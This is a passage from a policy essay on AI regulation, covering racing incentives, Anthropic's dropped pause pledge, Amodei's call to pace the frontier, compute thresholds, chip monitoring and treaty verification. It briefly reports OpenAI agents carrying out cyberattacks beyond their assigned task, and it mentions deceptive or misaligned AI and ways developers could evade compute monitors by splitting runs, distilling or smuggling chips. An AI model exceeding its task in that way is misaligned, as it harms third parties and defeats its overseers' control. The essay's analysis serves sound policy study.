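If racing against a cautious rival were worth only 8, perhaps because customers distrust a rushed product, each company would stay cautious as long as it trusted the other to do so. The two might then need inspectors more than penalties. People who hope for voluntary restraint must believe that the real payoffs are similar to these.

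But if B is in a country the law does not reach, B races whatever happens, while A holds back to avoid the penalty. B gets 14 and A gets nothing. That is unlikely to reassure A's government, even though one racer may still be safer for the world than two.

AI companies could try to set rules for one another. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026), lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, accept that a consortium of developers might write better safety standards than a government could. But they point out that the consortium would have no legal power over a member that broke the standards, or over a company that never joined. They call it "a recipe for disaster" to trust every company to comply when many billions of dollars are at stake.

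### The dropped pledge and the calls for pacing

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is a partial test of this argument. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy lists safeguards it must introduce as its models become more capable, and the policy used to include a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor covered the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, as did Transformer in *The end of voluntary pauses*.

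This is roughly what we should expect if the competition argument is right. A company with a long lead can stop for six months and still be ahead, but a company in a close race may lose its customers. Competition may not have been the only reason, since Anthropic may also have come to expect less from a pause. But rivals have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can withdraw once keeping it would hurt its business. If the pledge had been a statute, Anthropic would have had to persuade a legislature to repeal it.

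Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry must improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, two developments changed his mind. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and agents run by OpenAI had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task, in an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He warned that more powerful agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months. He also thought that even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

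Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators permanent access to its systems, much like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

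Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic adopted the evaluators on its own and that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the payoff table, because Anthropic acted before its rivals had agreed to. But evaluators are fairly cheap and do not slow a company down by themselves, and Anthropic did not offer to take the more expensive step of slowing its progress alone.

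Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, also endorsed the call, but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them might limit misuse, but it would do much less about loss of control inside a company.

Even voluntary coordination among AI developers may need government help. Amodei presents such coordination as a supplement to regulation, because "passing laws can take time" and AI is advancing quickly. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Competition law is one likely obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Winter and Bullock suggest that governments clarify which safety information it allows developers to share.

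Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for customers and investors is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A limit on every company's progress could benefit Anthropic by making it harder to overtake. The proposal could still be good for the public, but Karpf has a point that a company with so much to gain should not set the limit.

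Governments were less enthusiastic than the companies. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, from Alberto's newsletter, reports that Donald Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described the slowdown as an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance. If A and B in the payoff table are states, there is no higher authority to impose the penalty.

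Amodei says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on selling it advanced chips. Like Anthropic's February policy, his position makes restraint depend on having a lead, but for a country rather than a company. The competition argument therefore makes a good case for binding rules within one jurisdiction, but a government that thinks its lead is small may refuse to pass them.

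### Safe methods and the people who ignore them

Some supporters of regulation think it matters more than alignment research. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* argues that a safe AI system does not protect anyone if someone else can build a dangerous one.

Yudkowsky's own answer was a "pivotal act", in which the first aligned superintelligence permanently prevents anyone from building an unaligned one. His toy example was melting all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. But *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* observes that the leading laboratories do not seem to be planning such an act. They talk instead about keeping powerful AI out of the wrong hands, which requires rules.

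On this argument, governments would have to limit who can run advanced AI, because careless or hostile people could ignore a safe method. A government that can deny such AI to almost everyone could also deny it to the leading laboratories, which would amount to a pause. If governments could keep up the pause, they would remove the danger without solving alignment. Alignment might still be worth having for its economic and medical benefits, but the industry could pay for that work itself.

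The weak step in the argument is going from stopping "almost everyone" to stopping "everyone". Leading developers might support a rule that stops only their competitors, and governments that want powerful AI might enforce it, but both would have reasons to fight a rule that stopped the leaders too. A ban would also have to hold for as long as anyone could build dangerous AI. If it ever failed, people would badly need the alignment research that had seemed unnecessary.

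A commenter objected that even one aligned system would make the world much safer, because it could detect and stop dangerous ones. The reply was that stopping people from building AI would usually mean acting against their will, which only a state could do legally, so the aligned system would be a tool for enforcing regulation. If it only defended people against dangerous systems that already existed, its success would depend on whether defence is easier than attack. The essay suggests that attack will probably be easier, but acknowledges that the chances are hard to quantify.

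Its conclusion is also narrower than its title suggests. It uses "regulation" to mean only measures that can limit anyone's access to advanced AI, and the regulation it proposes would apply everywhere, indefinitely. Even if the whole argument is correct, it gives no particular reason to support incident reports or age checks.

### Mutually assured deregulation

Opponents of AI rules often say that a country cannot risk adopting them while its rivals press ahead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", meaning that a country gives up safety rules now in the hope of winning the race and fixing any problems later. Abiri thinks this strategy fails even for someone who cares only about national security.

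He identifies three assumptions behind it: that a lead in AI would last long enough to be useful, that regulation would slow developers down considerably, and that getting ahead without safeguards would make a country safer.

Abiri argues that leads in AI disappear quickly. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. If he is right, the entry of 14 in the payoff table is too high, at least for states. A country would gain little by racing ahead and lose little by regulating alone. This would be a good answer to Koonin's fear that states would lose too much by holding back.

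But the gap may not stay that small. Alberto wrote in September 2026 that two American companies dominated the frontier and that China was too far behind to threaten them. A small gap can also worry a government more than a large one, because it could lose the lead after a few months of delay. And if dangerous capabilities spread within months, they will also spread from countries without rules.

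Abiri's evidence on delay is mixed. He notes that the median time the US drug regulator takes to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms gave the agency fixed deadlines and more resources. This shows that a well-funded regulator can be faster than a badly funded one, but not that regulation is faster than no regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the whole regulatory process. Abiri also presents a survey of investors as early data on AI regulation, but the survey is about digital assets. He concedes that bad rules can be costly, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

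Abiri tests the assumption about security over three periods, which he takes from testimony that Amodei gave to the US Senate in July 2023.

Over the next year or so, the danger is cheap deception and cyberattacks. A convincing fake costs almost nothing to make, but checking it still takes time. In May 2023 a fabricated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly sent share prices down, and in 2024 a fake video of Joe Biden swearing reached 28 million views on X without a label. Abiri proposes labels that record where a file came from, rules requiring platforms to reveal how they choose what to promote, and liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. Without these, he argues, nobody from model developer to advertiser faces consequences for spreading falsehoods, and foreign propagandists benefit.

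A country can enforce its rules on a platform that has offices, users and revenue there, even if the propagandist is in Moscow. The other parts of the argument lack this advantage. Labels are a weaker tool because a propagandist can choose software that doesn't add them.

Over a horizon of one to three years, Abiri fears biological weapons, because AI could supply much of the expertise that an attacker lacks. Governments could respond by screening DNA orders, testing models before release and controlling exports. Abiri argues that these safeguards weaken in a race. Companies do less red teaming if the market rewards the fastest release, developers arrange their training to stay under compute thresholds that nobody enforces, and states loosen their export controls to help their own industries.

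Amodei warned in 2023 that within two to three years AI could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out biological attacks. In June 2026 he wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" those to cybersecurity, so the danger seems to be coming somewhat later than he feared. That gives governments a little more time, but it is hardly a reason to remove DNA screening. Many critics of regulation also want the screening, so few of them oppose this part of Abiri's case.

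*More than three years.* The case for racing is at its most ambitious here, since the prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Abiri defines as AI that matches or exceeds people in strategically important kinds of thinking. He answers three arguments for getting there first:

- *Democracies must build it before dictatorships do, so that it has good values.* Abiri replies that others can steal or copy a model and remove its safeguards, so being first does not keep it in good hands. He supports this with a claim that the parameters of Meta's Llama 3 leaked within days, but the news report he cites dates from March 2023 and concerns an earlier model. The general point survives the mistake.
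- *Researchers can only make advanced AI safe by experimenting on it, and rules would keep them from it.* Abiri replies that researchers already have full access to today's models and still cannot prevent deception in them. Rules can also leave room for research. In 1975 biologists at Asilomar in California agreed on strict precautions for work with recombinant DNA, and the research went on for decades without a recorded harm to public health.
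- *The leader's advantage grows by itself, while everyone shares the benefits of safety research.* Abiri replies that early rules bring advantages too, such as better monitoring and a basis for agreements with other countries.

His last reply is weak because he gives little evidence that such benefits would outweigh a growing lead in AGI. His main argument, which also counts against Cochrane's advice to wait, is that people might be unable to recall a misaligned AGI, so rules would have to apply before anyone switched it on.

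Abiri makes a good case that removing safeguards can leave a country less secure. His argument does less to show that regulation will make a country secure, because a country could keep every safeguard he mentions and still be harmed by a system built elsewhere. He accepts this and wants countries to coordinate. His argument is therefore most useful against people who would abolish rules to win the AI race, and less useful against those who think rules are harmless but insufficient.

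### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock propose a middle position they call radical optionality. They would avoid heavy restrictions for now but spend a lot on making governments able to impose good ones later.

Supporters of regulating now or preparing to assume there is a real chance of transformative AI within ten years, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They also assume that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, and that governments will eventually have to oversee a technology with such large military uses. Building an agency that can do this takes years. A government that waits until the danger is obvious may therefore panic and regulate too harshly, or regulate so incompetently that it harms companies without protecting the public.

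Winter and Bullock put *information* first on their list. The Biden administration proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would have had to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after Trump revoked the order behind it. Winter and Bullock would bring back such reports, make companies publish information that is less sensitive, and later add independent audits, which are somewhat more burdensome.

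*Whistleblowers* matter because releasing a dangerous model may be legal. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found thousands of previously unknown flaws in software, and Winter and Bullock think it would probably have been legal to release a similar model without warning anyone. An employee who reported such a plan might have no protection. California's transparency law for frontier developers protects people who reveal catastrophic risks, but only if managing those risks is part of their job. A federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone who tells the appropriate agency about a substantial and specific danger, much as railway workers are already protected when they report hazardous conditions.

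*Definitions* should be easy to change. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and it had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model it was built on. The comparison is rough because that sum excludes the company's other costs. Correcting the threshold would have required another bill, whereas an agency with authority over the definition could have changed it much faster.

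Staff are the most important part. Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times as much money as its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even the British budget is far too small. They suggest a reserve of private experts the US government could call on in an emergency. They also want governments to test models themselves and to set security standards that make the models harder for foreign spies to steal.

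People who favor regulating AI now, or preparing to, oppose federal laws that would stop American states from regulating it before a federal alternative exists. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation in 2025, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The ban would have taken options away from government, and Congress passes so few laws that it might not have replaced them for years.

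The word "radical" refers to the spending. Winter and Bullock say governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount, because even a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify the cost when so much is at stake. That argument would justify almost any programme with a small chance of helping, including several that work against each other, and it doesn't help a government decide whether to spend its next million on model evaluators or hospital computer security. Their individual proposals are cheap enough to justify without this argument.

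In a shorter version of the essay, Bullock (2026) explains why both sides could accept the plan. Someone who wants strict rules now should still prefer it to the present situation, because better information and staff would improve the eventual rules. Someone who distrusts regulation may prefer a government that can respond precisely to one that overreacts after an accident. The plan also fits well with Weil's liability scheme, under which a court needs evidence of what a developer knew.

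The plan overlaps with what some critics already want, such as Koonin's record-keeping duties and the incident reports that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. A critic who accepts such duties has accepted some regulation for long-run problems. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026) concedes that safety and innovation sometimes conflict, but the plan postpones dealing with those cases.

Critics who distrust governments' motives have more reason to reject the plan. Bullock admits that it might look like giving regulators powers and trusting them not to imagine reasons to use them. He and Winter answer that the powers they propose are mostly for gathering information, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They deliberately leave out wider emergency powers, which would be useful in a catastrophe but which a government could also use against its opponents. Winter and Bullock think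 the US defence department has already abused such powers to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute.

Supervision by politicians has its own dangers. A reader of Bullock's article pointed out that the Supreme Court had just ended the independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, so the president can now dismiss its members at will. It will be harder to build up a body of experts if each new president can dismiss their leaders.

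### Deciding when to use the option

Governments could set up all the evaluators, reports and secure channels this advice calls for and still never restrain anybody if, each time the evaluators found something alarming, someone argued that the evidence was not yet good enough. Another reader of Bullock's article called deciding when to act the harder problem.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei says that Anthropic and others had focused on measures that kept options open, because going further seemed impossible. He defends that choice because a detailed law would probably have missed the real risks at the time. But he writes that "the risks are clearly here" now.

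Amodei wants rules like those for aircraft. Independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable. Amodei is a developer, so Karpf's question about his interests applies here too, although he is asking for a power that a government could use against his own company.

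Amodei's main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, which Winter and Bullock had used in April as a reason to protect whistleblowers. In July, a month after Amodei's essay, Bullock still recommended avoiding overregulation while building capacity. Amodei and Bullock agreed on the value of preparation and looked at the same model, but drew different conclusions about whether the time for preparation was over.

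Congress might also be unable to act when the time came. Winter and Bullock cite the fact that only 27 of its bills became law in 2023 to argue against a ban on state rules. That fact also counts against their own plan if the heavy restrictions need a new statute. By then, as Collingridge warned, the industry would be harder to change, and a government that had waited too long might be unable to restrain AI at all.

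One of their suggestions, the if-then rule, partly solves this. It works like one of Dickinson and Frazier's sunrise clauses but takes effect only if a danger appears, so a legislature can pass it while the restriction still burdens nobody. For example, if independent testers find that a model helps untrained people make a dangerous virus, the rule might bar the developer from releasing the model until safeguards pass a further test. Critics would know that the rule will never take effect if the danger never appears, and advocates would not have to win the vote again during a crisis.

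The condition would be difficult to write. A precise one can go out of date, as the SB 1047 threshold did, while a vague one lets officials decide whether it has been met, perhaps under pressure from a president who wants the model released. Conditions also work best for dangers that a test can reveal. A legislature could much more easily define the point at which a model becomes useful for making weapons than the point at which people have lost too much influence over their government.

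## Whether limits on AI development can be enforced and kept up to date

An if-then rule helps only if the government can still enforce the restriction when the danger appears. Suppose testers find a dangerous capability in 2029 and the government wants to stop anyone from training a more capable model. It would have to know who had enough computing power to train one and how they were using it.

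Koonin thinks governments could not know this, because AI development has no physical signature for inspectors to detect. Barnett (2026) disagrees in *The Closing Window*, arguing that governments can still find the chips and data centres that training requires, but may soon lose this ability. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

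### What inspectors could detect

Koonin and Barnett agree that a finished model is very hard to control. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves copies of a model on many chips, so a developer could not prove that it had deleted a dangerous model. Barnett concludes that governments should act before anyone trains such a model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few.

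Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on a rented cluster. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token of text. With 15 trillion tokens, a realistic amount, the run would need about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. If an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run would occupy about 2,000 H100s for three months, and the cloud company would know who had rented them.

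The company could probably also tell what the chips were doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware. One of these, software that monitors power use, network traffic and processor activity, has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. But nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when customers spread a training run over several providers.

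Software that detects AI training can produce many false alarms even if it is 95 per cent accurate. Suppose 10 of 10,000 computing jobs are AI training, and the software correctly classifies 95 per cent of both training and other jobs. It would flag about 510 jobs, about 500 of them wrongly. Inspectors would have to narrow the search first, perhaps to the largest jobs.

If the owner of a data centre didn't cooperate, inspectors could look for electricity use and heat. Training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, drew about 150 kilowatts on average, which would hardly stand out in an industrial district. A training run of 10^26 operations would need about 32,000 H100 chips for three months. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw about 22 megawatts. Koonin's claim is therefore much more plausible for small training runs than for the largest ones. But inspectors couldn't tell from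 power use alone whether a large data centre was training AI or simulating the climate.

His argument about measuring danger is stronger. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can check physical measurements against objective standards, whereas nobody has a comparable method for detecting an AI system's harmful effects before they occur. A treaty could limit how much computation developers use, but computation is only a rough proxy for danger.

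### Barnett's regime

The regime is based on a draft treaty by Barnett and others at MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that nearly every other country would join. It would work as follows:

1. *Set a compute threshold.* Governments ban training runs above a certain number of operations. The draft treaty puts the limit at 10^24. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.
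2. *Move chips into monitored data centres.* Nobody may keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, anywhere else. Inspectors check that the chips in monitored sites run existing models and do not train forbidden ones.
3. *Track the production of chips.* Governments follow new chips from the factory and make sure that only monitored data centres receive them.
4. *Restrict research.* Researchers may not work on methods that would make AI more capable in general or let people train large models on scattered computers. Officials interview researchers and rely partly on whistleblowers.
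5. *Let other countries check.* Each government applies the rules at home and gives its rivals enough access to confirm that it has done so.

The treaty's limit is strict enough to forbid anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models, which would preserve many of the benefits that Koonin thinks voters would refuse to give up. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would still mean forgoing useful new AI, giving up the American lead and creating some risk of authoritarian abuse.

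Checking what the chips do is the least developed part. Ansari finds that governments could already use cloud companies' records and visit data centres, but that the methods most useful for a treaty are the least mature. For example, there is no working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter that counts operations on the chip. The H100 chip has counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that chips with them would take another 4 years to become common enough.

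Work that began in 2026 might therefore finish between about 2032 and 2034. That would leave little or no time to spare, because Ansari estimates that governments could lose their leverage over chip production by 2032 on pessimistic assumptions or 2036 on optimistic ones.

Until then, inspectors could live at the data centres and watch the chips. As a last resort, governments could disconnect the chips and invite their rivals to confirm that the chips had no power. This would be easy to check, but it would also end all the useful work the chips were doing. Koonin's objection that people want the benefits of AI therefore applies most strongly to the version of the regime that is easiest to verify today.

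Monitoring can work without being tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence for inspectors. A state laboratory could alter a few chips, but Ansari doubts that it could alter thousands one at a time. A more serious possibility is that a state secretly inserts a flaw during design or manufacturing, so that every chip carries it.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett describes 15 developments that would make the regime harder or impossible to run. He puts them in four groups and judges whether governments could reverse each one:

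| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | Someone finds a way to fool the monitors | Existing chips spread too widely; governments lose track of new production | |
| **Thresholds** | | Large models can train on scattered clusters; limits on research fail | Algorithms become more efficient; new methods or computation at run time replace large training runs |
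| **Dangerous models** | | | A developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model, releases it, or releases one that can survive without human help |
| **Politics** | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody punishes violations | Society depends on AI; power spreads to more countries, or the United States and China go to war | |

Two of Koonin's main worries are that governments will refuse inspections and fail to punish cheating. Barnett considers both failures reversible. A government that refuses inspectors this year could admit them next year if a disaster frightened it. But researchers cannot unlearn a more efficient method, and nobody can recall a published model. If Barnett is right, governments that wait for the politics to improve may lose the technical means of control. Koonin could fairly answer that a government's change of mind may be possible but unlikely.

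The failures can also cause one another. If an AI system could do AI research, limits on human researchers would achieve much less, and better algorithms might soon make the compute threshold useless. Barnett therefore calls a system "catastrophically dangerous" if it could substantially help build a harmful successor, even if it could do no great harm itself. His regime assumes that no existing model meets this definition, but that assumption is becoming harder to rely on. Amodei gave AI's growing role in building its successors as one reason he wanted a slowdown.

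Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and he recommends acting early for that reason. This is a good argument for measures that place little burden on developers, such as requiring them to report their stocks of chips. It is a weaker argument for more burdensome measures, because a government could use it at any date to justify almost any restriction. Barnett also suggests discouraging the sale of AI chips to small buyers and having them rent computing power from large cloud companies. This would make the chips easier to find, but it would also make those companies even more powerful.

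### How quickly a threshold wears out

Even a perfectly enforced threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to achieve the same results with less computation. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^26 operations today. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, after t years it will be

10^26 / r^t

The table uses three published estimates of r. It also gives the number of H100s needed to finish the training in 90 days, at the speed assumed earlier, and the time until the compute needed for the capability falls below 10^24, where the draft treaty's ban begins.

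| Yearly fall in the requirement | Operations needed after three years | H100s for a 90-day run | Years until the requirement falls below 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 32,000 | Never |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | 2.6 |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 | 1, for about 13 days | 1.1 |

At the slowest of the three rates, the treaty would still ban the capability after three years. At 6 times a year, a developer could train it legally with approval and monitoring. At 60 times a year, a developer would need no approval and could train it in less than a day on the 16 H100s that anyone may own.

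The rate of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the study's exact result as a halving every eight months, or a factor of 2.83 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the likely range at roughly 2 to 6. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other estimates, of about 3 and 4.

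The rate of 6 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many test results into one capability score. It estimates that better methods add 0.297 points a year when computation stays the same. Multiplying computation by e (about 2.72) adds 0.168 points, so a year of better methods is worth as much as multiplying computation by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Other versions of the analysis gave rates from 1 to 50, and a rate of 1 would mean that better methods did not weaken the threshold at all.

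The rate of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. For each level of capability, the analysis follows the models that reached that level with the least computation so far. The weighted average across levels is 60, but the median is 16. The author's own forecast for the next year was about 20, with an 80 per cent chance of a rate between 2 and 200.

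Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that the estimates differ so much because companies often keep their training computation secret and some tune their models to do well on tests. Its guess is a rate of 10, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. At the ends of that interval, the capability in our example would need 1.25 × 10^25 or 8 × 10^20 operations after three years. The first is more than 15,000 times the second, so a legislature could not safely write a fixed schedule for lowering the threshold.

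These rates might also overstate how quickly a threshold would become outdated under Barnett's regime. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, with an older design. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the largest gains appear only in large training runs, someone limited to a small cluster will benefit less. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so it is uncertain whether the results apply to runs a million times larger. The regime would also slow progress by restricting research, unless AI systems took it over.

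Hardware is also getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. At that rate, a dollar buys 2.2 times as much computation after three years. Combined with the slowest rate in the table, this makes the capability about 60 times cheaper to train.

Governments also disagree about what a threshold is for. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, while President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the European figure to 10^26 because the computation used to train the largest models is growing so quickly. The International AI Safety Report puts this growth at about 5 times a year. A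 threshold meant to single out the leading developers therefore has to rise over time, while one meant to prevent a particular capability has to fall, so a single number can't serve both purposes for long.

### What a training threshold misses

A developer can improve a model without a large new training run. Many models now give better answers when they use more computation to answer a user's question. A threshold that counts only training computation misses these gains. Barnett's regime might still catch the most extreme cases, because a model that needed a huge amount of computation at run time would have to run in a monitored data centre.

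In *distillation*, a small model learns to imitate a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, and took only 3 per cent of the computation to train. A company could train a large model in secret, never release it, and sell a small copy that fell below the threshold. A law that covers only released models would not apply to the large one. Barnett's regime would forbid training the large model, but people could still distil models that already existed.

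Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train it originally. Ansari reports the view that fine-tuning will become too common for regulators to track in practice.

Developers might also hide a large training run by splitting it into smaller ones, as criminals split a large sum of money into deposits too small for a bank to report. Training BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations, which a developer could in theory split into 58 runs of 10^22. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using computers on several continents, connected over the ordinary internet. In one case the computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, which leaves little traffic to detect. It is unclear whether this method can keep pace with the largest training runs.

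A lower threshold would not solve all these problems. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) studied more than 5,000 open-weight models and found that the model size needed to reach a given test score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He then simulated disinformation campaigns, voice-cloning fraud and similar schemes. Ten older Nvidia chips would provide enough computing power for any of them, though it isn't certain that such small models would do the work well enough. Legitimate work, such as predicting protein structures or training recommendation systems, needed more computation than the schemes did, so a limit low enough to stop the schemes would also stop that work.

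Puri's schemes mostly involve near-term harms, so they are weak evidence against using compute thresholds for catastrophic ones. But they show that such thresholds work only for dangers that require a lot of computation, and a danger may stop requiring so much after a few years.

### Chips, smuggling and open-weight models

Advanced chips are made in very few places. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made reasonably advanced logic chips, and only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States made the most advanced ones. A single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the most advanced machines for printing chips. Barnett thinks this concentration makes new chips much easier to track than those already sold.

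Most AI computing power is also in relatively few large data centres, and most AI chips are in the United States. But Barnett warns that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. The number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the total. If smugglers took only 1 per cent of a million chips, they would have 10,000. That would be too few to train our imaginary capability in 90 days today, when it needs 32,000 H100s, but more than enough after three years at any of the three rates.

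Experts who agree on the facts about chip smuggling may still disagree about how much it matters because they have different policies in mind. Ansari quotes the governance researcher Haydn Belfield's assessment that most studies find chip diversion to be "relatively small and insignificant". It may be insignificant for export controls, which succeed if they keep a rival several years behind, but Barnett's regime has to prevent even one large secret training run. Smuggled chips are a particular problem for that regime because they leave investigators no reliable sales records to follow.

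In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that governments treat AI chips somewhat like the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons, by keeping inventories, monitoring shipments and requiring chips to reveal where they are. A chip could do this by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. But chips without this feature, including most of those already sold, would remain hard to find.

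Hendrycks and colleagues also expect states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, which works only if states can find the data centres. If Koonin is right that there is nothing to detect, neither deterrence nor inspection would work.

China may also learn to make advanced chips without foreign help. The experts Ansari cites disagree about how close it is. Some think its chip-making is generations behind, while others think its best chips are approaching recent Western designs. If China catches up, export controls would be much less effective, and monitoring its chip factories under a treaty would require its consent.

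Open-weight models shorten the time governments have to react. If the best closed model gains a dangerous capability, an open one will probably gain it later, and the lag between them is the time available to prepare. DeepSeek-R1 seemed to match OpenAI's closed model o1 about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1, with less training computation. Later in 2025, Scher and colleagues guessed that the nearest Chinese company was around six months behind the United States. Neither figure is an average over many models, and the second compares countries, whose best models may be open or closed.

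The rates in the erosion table give another way to estimate the lag. If an open-weight developer has a tenth of the leader's computing power but learns of new methods equally quickly, it will match the leader's current model after

log 10 / log r

years. That is 25 months if r is 3, 15 months if r is 6, and 7 months if r is 60. DeepSeek's shorter lag suggests that progress was fast, that its disadvantage in computing power was less than tenfold, or that it learned from o1 in some other way. A law that took two years to pass would probably come too late in most of these cases.

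### What earlier treaties could measure

Koonin compares AI with nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and greenhouse gases, and concludes that a broad agreement on AI would fail. The comparison is more encouraging if we ask what each earlier agreement measured and why states complied.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons while they were enemies. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on international coordination of climate engineering, credits satellite images, inspections and exchanges of data for making the limits believable. Under the INF Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, inspectors had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. They could do so because the two carried different arrangements of warheads. Koonin's general point about self-interest still holds. The treaty ended in 2019 after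 the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile and withdrew.

Like nuclear material, AI chips are expensive, countable and made by few suppliers. Inspectors could therefore compare a country's declared stock with sales records and visit the sites, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with uranium. But chips give off no radiation that would reveal them at a border, and models, unlike uranium, can be copied. The agency also works only with the consent of states, and its system took decades to build. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that researchers draw a more modest lesson from the nuclear case, that rivals can exchange information and build confidence where formal inspection proves too difficult. The United States and China could begin by telling each other where their largest data centres are.

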